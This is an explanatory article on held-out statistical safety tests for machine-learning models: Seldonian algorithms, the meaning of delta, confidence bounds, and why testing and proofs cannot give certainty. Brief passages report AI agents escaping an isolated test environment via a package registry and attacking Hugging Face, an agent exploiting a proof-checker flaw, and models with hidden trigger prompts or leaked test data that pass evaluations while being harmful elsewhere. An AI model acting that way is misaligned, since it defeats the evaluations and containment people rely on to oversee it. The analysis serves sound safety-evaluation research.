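# Held-out safety tests and the confidence level delta: what passing a test guarantees about a machine-learning model

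## How a held-out safety test decides whether to approve a model

A held-out safety test is a statistical check that a developer runs on a trained machine-learning model before deploying it. The developer sets some data aside at the start, trains and selects the model without them, and then uses those data to estimate how much harm the model does. The model passes only if the estimate, plus a margin for sampling error, stays within a limit that the developer chose beforehand. The size of the margin depends on delta, also chosen beforehand, which is the largest probability the developer will accept that the whole procedure returns a model that breaks the limit.

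Suppose a company wants to release a language model and will tolerate harmful responses to at most 5% of prompts. It holds back 1,000 prompts, collects one response to each, and has a judge (a person or another model) label every response harmful or not harmful. It sets delta, a probability of error in its procedure, at 0.05. This number is unrelated to the 5% limit, which is a rate of harm in the model's behaviour.

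The scheme in this form comes from reinforcement learning, where software learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from the outcomes of past actions. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), the user sets a floor for performance and a delta, and the algorithm returns either a new policy or nothing. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019), published in *Science*, replaced the performance floor with a limit on any measure of bad behaviour the user defines. It calls algorithms that meet such constraints Seldonian, a name that *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) had already taken from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

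Later papers applied similar tests to language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) puts a Seldonian test at the end of the training that makes a chatbot helpful and harmless. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) draws on a related statistical literature to certify, in a very similar way, the written instructions for a model that screens out attacks. In the simpler of its two procedures, the certification data are not used to write the instructions. In the other, certification results can guide the rewriting, but only through a restricted channel that keeps the guarantee valid.

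### The true rate of harm and the rate in a sample

The company cares about the true rate of harm, which is the probability that the model responds harmfully to a prompt drawn at random from those it will face in use. Nobody observes this rate, so the company has to rely on the sample rate, which is the number of harmful responses divided by 1,000.

The true rate of harm can't be calculated directly, even for a single prompt, because there are too many possible responses. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* that the number of possible responses is the size of the model's vocabulary raised to the power of the response length. For a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces and a response 100 word-pieces long, that is roughly 10 to the power 470. So they sample responses, have a classifier or a human label them, and use the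 labels to bound the probability of harm.

The true rate also depends on the model's settings. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model's responses to one prompt at two temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of words is). They saw no harmful responses at 0.7 and four at 1.0. If a company tests a model at one temperature and deploys it at another, the test's guarantee doesn't cover the deployed model.

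A sample rate is good evidence about the true rate only if the company samples its prompts properly. The standard bounds assume that prompts are drawn independently from one fixed population, and the result is useful only if that population matches the prompts the model will receive in use. If the company writes 100 prompts and rewords each of them ten times, the resulting 1,000 prompts provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent ones. If its own staff write all the prompts, the result applies only to staff-written prompts. With proper sampling, any gap between the sample rate and the true rate is due to chance, and probability theory limits how large that gap is likely to be.

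### Writing down the constraint

Before any testing, the user writes a constraint function, g, that measures unsafe behaviour. A model is unsafe exactly when its true g is above zero. For the company, g is the true rate of harmful responses minus 0.05, where 0.05 is the tolerance, often written tau. A model with a true rate of 4% has a g of −0.01 and meets the constraint, while a model with a true rate of 6% has a g of 0.01 and violates it.

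The quantity g doesn't have to be a rate. One experiment by Thomas and colleagues in the *Science* paper predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from entrance exams. In that experiment, g was the gap between the average prediction error for men and the average prediction error for women, minus a tolerance of 0.05. Another experiment adjusted insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients, and g was the increase in low blood sugar compared with the existing treatment. Nobody knows the value of g for any particular model, but the user doesn't need it to run the test. In the simplest version, the user only has to supply a way of scoring data points such that the scores average out to g.

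The test only provides evidence about g, so what passing it means depends on how g is defined. Chittepu and colleagues define g as the average harmfulness of responses, as scored by a trained "cost model", minus a tolerance. This average can stay low even if a few responses score as very harmful, as long as enough others score as very harmless. Passing this test is therefore different from keeping harmful responses under 5%, even though both requirements can be written as "g is at most zero".

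The user also sets delta at this stage. A UMass Amherst tutorial on the framework defines delta as the maximum probability that the algorithm returns a solution with g above zero. This probability describes the algorithm's behavior across all the data sets it might have received.

### One candidate, chosen on other data

Next the developer splits the data into two parts. The first is used to train and select a single model, the candidate. The second, the safety data, has m points and is used only for the safety test. Thomas and colleagues in 2015 used a fifth of their data to search for a candidate and the rest for the test, and the simplest algorithm in the *Science* paper splits its data the same way. But in one experiment with a training set of 72,000 samples, Chittepu and colleagues reserved 4,000 for the test.

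Some data is held out for the final test because choosing a model by its test results biases those results. Suppose the company trained 100 models, ran each on the same 1,000 prompts, and put forward the one with the fewest harmful responses. That model is probably one of the better ones, but it is probably also one of the luckier ones, so its rate of harmful responses on those prompts will tend to understate its true rate. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, connect this to the optimizer's curse in decision theory and note that selection creates the bias even when each separate estimate is unbiased. Testing the chosen model on fresh prompts avoids this bias.

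According to UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, the guarantee holds regardless of how the developer arrives at the candidate model, provided the safety data played no part. Nobody therefore has to prove anything about the training method.

A crude method will mostly produce candidates that fail, so Seldonian algorithms usually try to pick one that is likely to pass. The tutorial's algorithm uses the training data to estimate each possible model's safety test result, and keeps only the models predicted to pass. These predictions tend to be too optimistic because the search has already fitted itself to the same data. To compensate, the algorithm doubles the margin at this stage, which the tutorial calls a hack. A bad prediction here changes how often the procedure returns a model, but doesn't change the cap on how often it returns an unsafe one.

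### The upper confidence bound

Now the candidate responds to the 1,000 held-out prompts and the judge labels the responses. From the labels the company computes an upper confidence bound on the true rate, a number that is at least as large as the true rate with probability at least 1 minus delta. The candidate passes if this number is no greater than 0.05. (Equivalently, one can subtract the tolerance first and check whether the bound on g is at most zero.)

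There are several ways to get such a bound. One that needs very few assumptions is Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to independent scores between 0 and 1 drawn from the same source. The chance that the mean of m such scores falls short of the true mean by t or more is at most exp(−2mt²). Set that expression equal to delta, solve for t, and t is the margin:

upper confidence bound = sample mean + √( ln(1/delta) / (2m) )

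The company scores a harmful response as 1 and a harmless one as 0, so the sample mean is the fraction of responses that are harmful. With delta at 0.05, ln(1/delta) is about 2.996. Dividing that by 2,000 gives about 0.0015, and the square root is about 0.0387, so the company adds 3.87 percentage points to the observed rate. Eleven harmful responses give 0.011 + 0.0387 = 0.0497, and the model passes. Twelve give 0.0507, and it fails. The margin doesn't depend on the labels, so the company can work out the pass mark of eleven before it runs any prompts.

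A model that violates the constraint can still pass the test if it happens to perform unusually well on the safety data. Such an unsafe approval can occur only if the bound falls below the true rate, so its probability is at most delta.

Now suppose the judge finds 40 harmful responses. The sample rate is 4%, which is under the limit, but the model fails because its upper bound is 0.0787. This strictness is justified because a model whose true rate is just above 5% would, by chance, give 40 or fewer harmful responses in about 8% of samples of 1,000. A company that accepted up to 40 would therefore approve such a model about 8% of the time, despite having promised to keep that chance to 5%. If it dropped the margin and accepted up to 50, it would approve the model more than half the time.

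The model with 40 harmful responses may have a true rate of 4%. In that case the company has rejected a model that meets its constraint, which is called a false rejection. The company can't tell from the 1,000 labels whether this has happened.

Some of the test's strictness comes from Hoeffding's formula and could be avoided. The formula has to cover every possible pattern of scores between 0 and 1, including the worst one, half zeros and half ones, where the sample mean varies most. At rates near 5% it varies far less. The Clopper-Pearson bound, which Jawad and colleagues use for their guardrails, is calculated from exact binomial probabilities, and under it a model with up to 38 harmful responses would pass on the company's numbers. Results from 12 to 38 therefore fail because Hoeffding's formula is loose, while results of 39 and above fail because the evidence is too weak at this delta.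 Hoeffding's cutoff is so strict that a model just over the 5% limit would meet it, with 11 or fewer harmful responses, less than once in a billion samples.

Hoeffding's bound is simpler than the exact binomial bound, and it also works when the judge grades harm on a sliding scale from 0 to 1, where the binomial calculation doesn't apply. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) tries both bounds. It describes Hoeffding's as a simple closed form and finds the exact bound often more suitable when few accepted answers are left to count. Many Seldonian algorithms instead use a bound from Student's t-test, which is usually tighter but relies on an approximation.

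### No Solution Found

The procedure returns the candidate if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise it returns No Solution Found, and the company keeps using what it had before. For Chittepu and colleagues, this fallback might be the base model from before safety training. In the diabetes experiment, it was the patient's existing treatment.

A test can return No Solution Found because the candidate is dangerous, because there is too little data, or because no model can meet all the user's requirements at once. With 500 prompts, the Hoeffding margin at the same delta is 0.0547, so even a model with no harmful responses would fail. *Seldonian Toolkit*, by Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, presents a software package for building these tests and shows the effect of too little data on made-up house prices, where the constraint was similar accuracy in two zip codes. The algorithm could return models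 with the required confidence only once it had about 1,000 data points. If the user's requirements conflict, No Solution Found is the correct output.

With enough data and an easy enough constraint, a safety test can approve every candidate. Chittepu and colleagues ran their procedure 30 times on a small language model with delta set to 0.1. Every candidate passed, and none was unsafe when checked on a large separate data set. This is encouraging but modest evidence about delta, because a procedure that returned an unsafe model 10% of the time would still have about a 4% chance of returning none in 30 independent runs.

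In the *Science* paper, Thomas and colleagues define No Solution Found as safe by assigning it a g of at most zero. They consider this reasonable when a system is already in place and keeping it causes no unacceptable behaviour, but add that the framework may not suit applications that require a decision. They also note that an algorithm that always returned No Solution Found would satisfy every constraint, so a developer has to judge a procedure partly by how often it returns something useful.

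The convention can also hide harm. Suppose the company's current model gives harmful responses to 9% of prompts, and a replacement with a true rate of 3% fails the test. Delta doesn't count that rejection as an error, even though users are left with a model that gives harmful responses three times as often.

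## Why no finite test can make the guarantee certain

Delta can be very small, but a developer who wants a useful test can't set it to zero. If a test relies on a finite random sample, and at least one possible result would lead it to approve a model, then it has some chance of approving an unsafe one. The premises of the argument for this fail in a few special cases, and one of these, mathematical proof, is a serious alternative to testing.

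### The argument

The company in the running example bases its decision only on the labels for m randomly drawn prompts, so the model's behaviour on all other prompts does not affect the decision.

A model with a true harm rate of 6% breaks the 5% limit. Each random prompt has a 94% chance of getting a harmless response from it, so the chance that all m responses are harmless is 0.94 to the power m. That is about 4.5% for 50 prompts and 0.2% for 100. For 1,000 prompts it is roughly 10 to the power −27, which is negligible in practice but not zero.

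A test that can approve a model must accept at least one pattern of labels, most naturally a spotless sample. The 6% model has a positive chance of producing any pattern, because the probability of each pattern is a product of m factors, each either 0.06 or 0.94. So whichever patterns the company accepts, this unsafe model has some chance of passing.

How often the 6% model passes a 1,000-prompt test depends on the pass mark. It passes about 3 times in 10^15 tests with the Hoeffding pass mark of 11 harmful responses, and about once in 800 tests with the exact binomial pass mark of 38.

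Medical trials have the same problem. Suppose a hospital tries a new treatment on 20 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and all 20 survive. If 85% of such patients survive on the existing treatment, a new treatment that made no difference would still have about a 4% chance of producing this result. Even a treatment that lowered survival to 80% would have about a 1% chance.

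Better analysis of the same data doesn't help. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, compares a safe model with an unsafe one that responds identically except on a small set of trigger prompts. If the sample contains no trigger, the two models produce the same data, so a tester can't use their responses to distinguish them. Srivastava also considers a tester who chooses each prompt based on earlier responses. If one prompt in 100,000 is a trigger and the triggers are scattered at random, 1,000 prompts chosen this way have at most a 1% chance of including a trigger. Random scattering is a worst case, and real harmful prompts often share features that a skilled tester can guess.

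Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, make a related argument about stricter claims, such as that a program never lets an attacker in. No finite list of failed attacks can establish this claim, though one successful attack refutes it. They cite the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. They also prove that, however good an AI is at proposing attacks, any fixed rule for when to stop looking will clear infinitely many unsafe programs.

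The company's claim is about a rate, so no finite test can prove or disprove it with certainty. A model whose true rate of harmful responses is 4% could, though it is extremely unlikely, give 1,000 harmful responses in a row.

### Approving nothing, or testing everything

A rule that rejects every model never approves an unsafe one, and the Hoeffding margin produces such a rule if the company insists on certainty. As delta approaches zero, ln(1/delta) grows without limit, and eventually even a sample with no failures does not pass. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* explains that Seldonian guarantees hold only with high probability because an algorithm that had to be certain would be unable to act. In the UMass Amherst press release *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees*, Thomas compares such an algorithm to Asimov's fictional robots, which are paralysed because their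 laws require certainty that no human will come to harm. In the novels, Seldon's remedy is to reason about safety in terms of probability.

Certainty is also possible if the company can test nearly every input. Suppose a model has only 20,000 possible inputs, all equally common in use, and always gives the same output for the same input. A 5% limit then allows harmful outputs on 1,000 of those inputs. If the company tests 19,000 different inputs and finds no harmful outputs, it knows that the model meets the limit. If it tests one fewer, the remaining 1,001 inputs could all produce harmful outputs, which would exceed the limit.

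This works only if the company knows that its list of inputs is complete. Kang and Kim point out that every real computer has finitely many states, so in principle someone could check them all. But a machine with n bits of memory can have 2 to the power n states, and real machines have billions of bits. Checking every prompt to a language model is just as infeasible, because there are as many possible prompts as possible responses of the same length. And because the model usually chooses its words partly at random, one harmless response to a prompt doesn't show that every response to it will be harmless.

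### Proving a property of the model

A mathematical proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. To get one for a neural network, a developer specifies a set of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet. A verification tool then calculates, layer by layer, limits on the values that each neuron can take for any input in the set. If every output within the limits meets the condition, the condition holds for every input in the set, even if there are infinitely many. If the limits are too loose to show whether the condition holds, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again on each.

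Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties in the main track and found counterexamples to another 1,182. As in 2025, the best tools combined this kind of bounding and splitting with fast graphics processors. The networks ranged from aircraft collision-avoidance systems with 300 neurons each to an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

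Most of these properties are much narrower than "at most 5% harmful responses". A typical one is that no change to a single image's pixels below a certain size will alter the network's classification. One benchmark covers every state within fixed bounds, but its control tasks have only two to six state variables. Another benchmark involves language, including medical queries, but the network is a small classifier with one hidden layer. Its input is a list of 30 numbers representing a sentence. Each specification covers a box of such lists around reworded versions of one sentence, and a new rewording might fall outside that box.

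Proofs about individual images also don't remove the need for statistics. Ladner and colleagues report an ordinary accuracy of 83.5% on 10,000 test images for one image classifier in the competition, which was trained to make verification easier. For 66% of the images, α,β-CROWN proved that the classification was correct and would stay correct under any sufficiently small change. Each proof is conclusive for its own image, but the 66% is a rate in a sample, so a developer who wants to know how often the property holds for new images still needs a confidence bound.

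Developers also can't count on finding a proof whenever a system is safe. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) proves that no computable procedure can correctly decide, for every program in a sufficiently broad class, whether it will stay safe indefinitely. The theorem doesn't apply to safety over a fixed number of steps, to narrower classes of program, or to procedures that may decline to answer. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) notes that someone might in principle prove a particular agent safe, but shows that every correct certification method fails to certify some safe agent. Developers who rely on proof will therefore have false rejections too. They can reduce the problem by designing a system from the start so that its safety is provable, as Kang and Kim recommend for systems that contain AI agents.

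### What a proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that a mathematical description of the system meets a written specification. The real system's safety depends on further conditions, which Kang and Kim set out.

The proof-checking software has to be correct, and the axioms have to be consistent. Lean, a widely used proof checker, recently had a flaw that an AI agent exploited to derive a false statement. In the neural network competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one verdict that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such verdict, and an early-stage tool had 955. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, while real networks compute with rounded numbers.

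The specification has to express what people mean by safety. For aircraft advisories, engineers can write conditions on a few measured quantities. Nobody has a comparable formula for a harmful response, so the company uses a judge. It could train a classifier to detect harm and try to prove something about the classifier's labels, but the proof wouldn't cover responses that the classifier mislabels.

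The description also has to be accurate. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. They got out through a package registry, a service that supplied them with software. Kang and Kim explain that OpenAI had tested the environment assuming that the registry only fetched packages, but the agents could also make it send other requests. If someone had proved the environment secure under that description, the proof would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped.

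*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies formal verification to rules for treating sepsis. It represents a patient as moving between clinical states with probabilities that depend on the treatment. Software can then calculate quantities such as the highest achievable chance of survival, but the result applies only to this simplified patient. Researchers usually estimate the probabilities from hospital records, so the proof relies on numbers that already contain sampling error.

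The company can't prove its 5% limit with mathematics alone either, because the true rate of harm depends on which prompts people will send. A proof could establish the rate for a precisely defined population of prompts, but the company would need data to show that its users' prompts resemble that population.

To use sampling, the company needs only prompts, responses and a judge, with no formal definition of harm and no access to the model's internal workings. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes statistical certificates for AI regulation on this basis. (It uses delta for the permitted failure rate, which is the tolerance in the company's example.) Sampling always leaves some probability of error, though a developer with plenty of data can make it tiny. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) describes its sampling-based guarantee as weaker in principle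 than a conventional proof, but achieves an error probability very close to zero.

### A proof about the test

Developers can also combine the two approaches by proving that the statistical test works as intended. *Mechanizing Soundness of Off-Policy Evaluation* (Yeager, Moss and colleagues, 2022) does this for a method used in Seldonian reinforcement learning. The method uses records of what happened under an old policy to estimate how well a new one would perform. It gives more weight to records in which the new policy would have been more likely to take the same actions, then uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate a lower bound on the new policy's average performance. The proof took about five person-months and 10,000 lines of code for HOL4, a proof checker.

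UMass Amherst's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit* describes this line of work as formal verification of the algorithms' safety and fairness guarantees. The theorem establishes that the calculated bound is correct with probability at least 1 minus delta, where the probability is over the data that the algorithm might have received. It doesn't prove that any particular policy is safe. If delta is 0.05, the bound can be wrong for up to 5% of data sets, and a developer who has one of those data sets may adopt a policy that performs worse than promised.

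The theorem also requires, for example, that performance lie within known limits and that the new policy never take an action that the old one had no chance of taking in the same situation. Yeager and colleagues leave it to future work to prove that the software implements the mathematics correctly.

### Sampling and the problem of induction

The philosopher David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no number of past observations logically guarantees anything about the next one. Random sampling doesn't refute this, but it does provide an error rate. Suppose the company draws 1,000 prompts at random from a log of ten million. Whatever the true rate of harm across the log, the chance that the sample understates it by 3.87 percentage points or more is at most 5%. The company doesn't have to assume that the prompts it left out resemble the ones it picked, because the random draw gave every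 prompt the same chance of selection. Someone who only notices that a model's last 1,000 responses were harmless can't calculate such a figure. Kang and Kim object to treating the independence of data as an axiom. The company can secure independence for the log through the way it draws the prompts, but it can't do so for next month's prompts. Applying the result to them is therefore extrapolation, and the 5% covers only the draw from the log.

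## What delta bounds: the chance that the procedure returns an unsafe model

When a 5% error rate comes from drawing data at random, it describes the draw and whatever the company does with the data afterwards. It doesn't describe the particular model that comes out. Thomas and colleagues write the guarantee as

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − delta

Here D is all the data the procedure uses, and a is the procedure, from training through the safety test. The output, a(D), is either a model or No Solution Found. Its true g is above zero only if the procedure returned an unsafe model.

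D is the only random element in the formula. For the company, D includes the training data, the 1,000 safety prompts, the candidate's responses to them, and any random numbers used in training. Different data might have led to a different candidate or a different verdict, so a(D) is uncertain until the company has the data. Once a model exists, its safety is no longer a matter of chance, because its true rate of harm is a fixed number, such as 4% or 6%, that is either within the limit or above it.

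Thomas and colleagues explain the probability by imagining the procedure repeated many times. If 1,000 companies in the same position each ran it on their own fresh data with delta at 0.05, on average at most 50 would release a model that breaks the limit. The others would release a safe model or get No Solution Found. A company that released a model could not tell from its own results whether that model breaks the limit.

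(Thomas and colleagues call delta the "confidence level". Most statisticians use that term for 1 − delta, so they would describe a test with delta at 0.05 as having 95% confidence.)

### Why the probability belongs to the procedure

A user might prefer a simpler promise: that the returned model is safe with probability 95%. In the supplement to their paper, Thomas and colleagues try writing this down and explain why it fails. Call the set of all safe models S, and ask for the most useful model θ that satisfies

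Pr( θ ∈ S ) ≥ 1 − delta

Any given θ is either in S or not, so the probability on the left is either 1 or 0. The condition requires it to be 1 whether delta is 0.05 or 0.5. So delta has no effect, and the instruction amounts to "pick the most useful safe model". Anyone who could follow it would already know which models are safe and wouldn't need a test.

People also use probabilities to describe how strongly evidence supports a claim about a settled fact, as when a doctor says there is a 95% chance that a patient already has a disease. Thomas and colleagues consider this reading too, under which the condition becomes B(θ ∈ S | D) ≥ 1 − delta, where B measures how strongly the data support the belief that θ is safe. They object that the list of acceptable models would then depend on the data, although the designer's goals presumably don't. More seriously, a procedure could satisfy this condition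 and still return unsafe models most of the time.

Suppose B comes from a confidence bound, so each unsafe model has up to a 5% chance of looking safe. Training may compare thousands of models, and some of the unsafe ones will look safe by luck. The procedure picks the most useful model among those that look safe. If harmful models tend to be more useful in other ways (a chatbot that never refuses may score well on helpfulness), it will often pick an unsafe one that passed by luck. The chance of an unsafe result can be as high as delta times the number of models.

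This objection defeats beliefs based on confidence bounds, but a strict Bayesian can answer it. If someone starts with correct prior probabilities for how safe each model is and updates them properly on the data, then 95% of the models given a 95% probability of being safe will be safe, however the procedure searches among them. But nobody has correct prior probabilities for a newly trained language model. The Seldonian guarantee doesn't need them, because it applies to the output of the whole procedure, including the search.

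### Tolerance and delta

The company has set both its tolerance and its delta to 5%, which makes them easy to confuse. The tolerance is the highest rate of harmful responses that one model may give across many prompts. A model with a true rate of exactly 5% still counts as safe, even though it will give about 50,000 harmful responses a day if it answers a million prompts a day.

Delta limits how often the procedure approves an unsafe model over many runs, each of which ends in a single verdict. If the company cuts delta from 0.05 to 0.001, the procedure will less often approve a model that gives more than those 50,000 harmful responses a day, but 50,000 a day will still be acceptable. Delta also doesn't limit how many more an approved model might give. Approving a model with a true rate of 5.1% counts as one unsafe approval, and so does approving one with a true rate of 60%, although the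 60% model has practically no chance of passing.

Thomas and colleagues give a medical example. A classifier labels tumours as benign or malignant, and the user considers it safe if it misses at most 0.1% of the malignant ones. This 0.1% tolerance is part of the definition of g. Delta limits the chance that the procedure, given randomly drawn data, returns a classifier that misses more. If delta is 0.05, that chance is at most 5%, but this is not a patient's chance of having a malignant tumour missed. With a safe classifier, the average risk for patients with malignant tumours is at most 0.1%. If the hospital's data happened to produce an unsafe classifier, the average risk is above 0.1% for as long as the hospital uses it.

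Official descriptions sometimes blur this distinction. An overview from UMass says that users choose the maximum probability of undesirable behaviour, and the *Science* paper introduces delta in almost the same words. A hospital manager who read only that phrase could easily set delta to 0.001 and believe that this limits harm to one patient in a thousand. The formal UMass definition given earlier is clearer because it refers to returning an unsafe solution.

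The notation adds to the confusion because delta usually means something else in chance-constrained programming, a branch of optimisation that dates from the 1950s. There it limits the chance that a fixed solution causes harm in the environment where it is used, which is a tolerance in the company's terms. Thomas and colleagues compare their guarantee to those in "probably approximately correct" learning theory, where "probably" corresponds to delta and "approximately" corresponds to the tolerance.

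### The proof

Chittepu and colleagues prove the guarantee for their method of training chatbots, and the same argument works for any held-out test of this kind. Let θ be the candidate and U the upper confidence bound on g(θ). The candidate passes if U is at most zero.

1. Suppose the procedure returns something unsafe. It can't be No Solution Found, which counts as safe, so it must be the candidate. This means that g(θ) is above zero and U is at most zero.
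2. Then g(θ) is greater than U. In other words, the upper bound is lower than the quantity it was supposed to bound.
3. So every unsafe approval involves a failure of the bound, and the probability of an unsafe approval can't be higher than the probability that the bound fails.
4. The bound fails with probability at most delta, by the definition of an upper confidence bound.

Therefore Pr( g(a(D)) > 0 ) ≤ delta, which is equivalent to the guarantee.

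Step 3 gives an inequality because the bound can also fail harmlessly. If a model's true rate is 3% and the upper bound comes out at 2.8%, the bound is wrong, but the company has still approved a safe model.

Step 4 requires the safety data to be independent of everything that went into choosing the candidate model θ. Hoeffding's inequality and similar results apply to a model fixed before the data are drawn, but θ depends on the training data. Once we treat the training data as given, θ is one fixed model. If the safety data are independent in this way, they are still 1,000 fresh draws, so the bound fails with probability at most delta. This holds for every possible set of training data, so it also holds on average across all of them.

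Chittepu and colleagues argue that the safety scores are independent of one another, but they leave implicit that the scores are also independent of the candidate. Thomas and colleagues state that the scores are independent of the candidate and give this as their reason for splitting the data.

Without this independence, the guarantee can fail completely. Suppose the 1,000 safety prompts leak into the training data, and the model learns to refuse them but responds harmfully to half of all other prompts. It will give no harmful responses in the test, so the company will approve it 100% of the time, despite having set delta to 0.05.

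The proof by Chittepu and colleagues also assumes that the average score follows a normal distribution, because it uses the t-test bound. Their appendix shows how to use Hoeffding's inequality instead. As written, the proof works only for a tolerance of zero, because their algorithm computes the bound from raw harm scores without subtracting the tolerance. Subtracting it from each score would fix this small gap.

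### Delta as a worst case

For most unsafe models, the chance of passing is far below delta. The exact binomial test has a pass mark of 38 harmful responses in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly 5%, the probability of 38 or fewer would be 4.4%, which is below delta, but the probability of 39 or fewer would be 6.0%, which is too high.

A model with a true rate of p passes if it gives 38 or fewer harmful responses. The probability of this is the sum, over k from 0 to 38, of

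C(1000, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(1000 − k)

where C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 1,000 responses are harmful.

| True rate of harm | Meets the 5% limit? | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | yes | over 99.9% |
| 3% | yes | 94% |
| 4% | yes | 41% |
| 5% | yes, exactly | 4.4% |
| 5.5% | no | 0.9% |
| 6% | no | 0.12% |

The chance of passing falls as the true rate rises, so the unsafe models most likely to pass are those just above the limit. A model with a true rate of 5.001% has almost the same chance of passing as a model at exactly 5%, which is 4.4%, and no unsafe model has a chance above 4.4%. This maximum is below 5% because the pass mark must be a whole number of harmful responses, and no whole number gives exactly 5%.

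The chance that the whole procedure returns an unsafe model also depends on how often training produces an unsafe candidate. Suppose that 30% of the data sets the company might have drawn lead to a model with a true rate of 6%, and the rest lead to one with a true rate of 3%. The procedure then returns an unsafe model with probability 0.3 × 0.0012, or about 0.04%. The company doesn't know these proportions, so it can't calculate this probability. But delta bounds it whatever the proportions are, even if training always produces a model with a true rate just over 5%.

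A looser bound lowers the real error rate further. Thomas and colleagues showed this with simulated job applicants. Their algorithms had to predict each applicant's aptitude, and the average prediction errors for two groups could differ by at most 0.1. They set delta to 0.05 and ran each algorithm 200 times at each of several data sizes. The version based on Hoeffding's inequality never returned a model that broke the limit, but it needed about 300,000 applicants to return a model in more than half of its runs. A less cautious version based on Student's t-test needed only about 10,000, and its error rate also stayed below 5%.

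### What experiments show about delta

To check delta by experiment, researchers have to run the whole procedure many times on different data sets and count how often it returns an unsafe model, so a single large data set isn't enough. In the experiment on Brazilian students' grades, Thomas and colleagues predicted each student's grade average with a model trained on the other 43,302 students. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, and the average errors for the two groups differed by 0.27 or 0.28 grade points. With three versions of the Seldonian algorithm, the difference was between 0.01 and 0.03, within the tolerance of 0.05.

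This is good evidence that the models treated men and women similarly by this measure, but it provides very little evidence about delta. Any two of the 43,303 training sets differ by only one student, so the experiment is nearly equivalent to running the procedure once.

In a more informative experiment on the same students, Thomas and colleagues predicted whether a student's grade average would be at least 3.0 out of 4.0. They tried five definitions of fairness. One required the shares of men and women with a favourable prediction to differ by at most 0.15. Another required similar shares of successful men and successful women to receive an unfavourable prediction. With delta set to 0.05, they ran the procedure 250 times for each definition and training set size. Each time, they drew a new training set at random and checked the resulting model on a larger group of the remaining students.

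The Seldonian algorithms' failure rates stayed below 5% for every fairness definition and training-set size. Standard algorithms usually returned unfair models. Two algorithms designed for fairness, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, often returned unfair models when the training set was small, even under definitions they were built for. The Seldonian algorithms did better on small training sets partly because they often returned No Solution Found, which can't count as a failure. The 250 runs overlap somewhat because all the training sets come from the same 43,303 students.

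The insulin experiment avoids this overlap because a simulator can generate fresh data for every run. Thomas and colleagues used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials for testing some diabetes treatments. They simulated one adult patient, whose insulin dose before each meal depended on two adjustable numbers. The algorithm could replace the doctor's initial range for these numbers with one of 27 narrower ranges. It was allowed at most a 5% chance of choosing a range that made low blood sugar worse.

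In 200 runs for each amount of data, the procedure never returned an unsafe model. It sometimes found an improvement with only a month of data, and always did with about five months. The safety constraint made a difference, because the same search without it often made low blood sugar worse when data were scarce, even though the objective penalised low blood sugar. The absence of failures also depended partly on a technique that used an approximate model of the patient to reduce noise in the estimates. Without that technique, the procedure failed in some runs, but well under 5% of them.

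However, this algorithm tested all 27 options on the same data instead of using a held-out safety test. It used a stricter bound for each option to account for the repeated testing. The experiment therefore supports the general kind of guarantee but doesn't directly check it for a held-out test.

The chatbot experiment by Chittepu and colleagues, with no unsafe models in 30 runs at a delta of 0.1, did use a held-out test. How much does it show? If the procedure really fails with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in N runs is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper confidence bound on the failure rate:

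p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

For 30 runs without a failure, the 95% confidence upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5%, just under the 10% that delta allows. The experiment needed at least 29 runs without a failure to support the claim. This is the same calculation as the company's, with runs in place of prompts. For 200 runs without a failure, as in the insulin experiment, the bound is 1.5%.

Showing with 95% confidence that a procedure's failure rate is at most 0.05, the chosen delta, takes at least 59 independent runs, even if none of them fails. Seldonian ML's *Tutorial E* repeats the fairness experiment on students' grades with newer software and 50 runs for each size of training set. It reports that the Seldonian algorithm was the only one that always satisfied the constraints. But even 50 runs without a failure can, on their own, only show that the failure rate is below about 5.8%.

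The 9.5% figure for the chatbot experiment is probably too optimistic. Chittepu and colleagues created their 30 training sets by bootstrap resampling, drawing at random, with replacement, from one data set. The runs therefore shared many prompts, and if the original data set was unrepresentative, they could all have failed together. If all 30 runs were certain to succeed or fail together, they would count as a single run, and the upper bound would be 95%.

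A more basic problem is that all 30 candidates passed, so Chittepu and colleagues would have gotten the same results without the test. The experiment shows that their training method reliably produced safe candidates at this tolerance, but it provides almost no evidence about how often the test would approve an unsafe one. To measure that, they would need to test candidates slightly over the limit and count how many pass.

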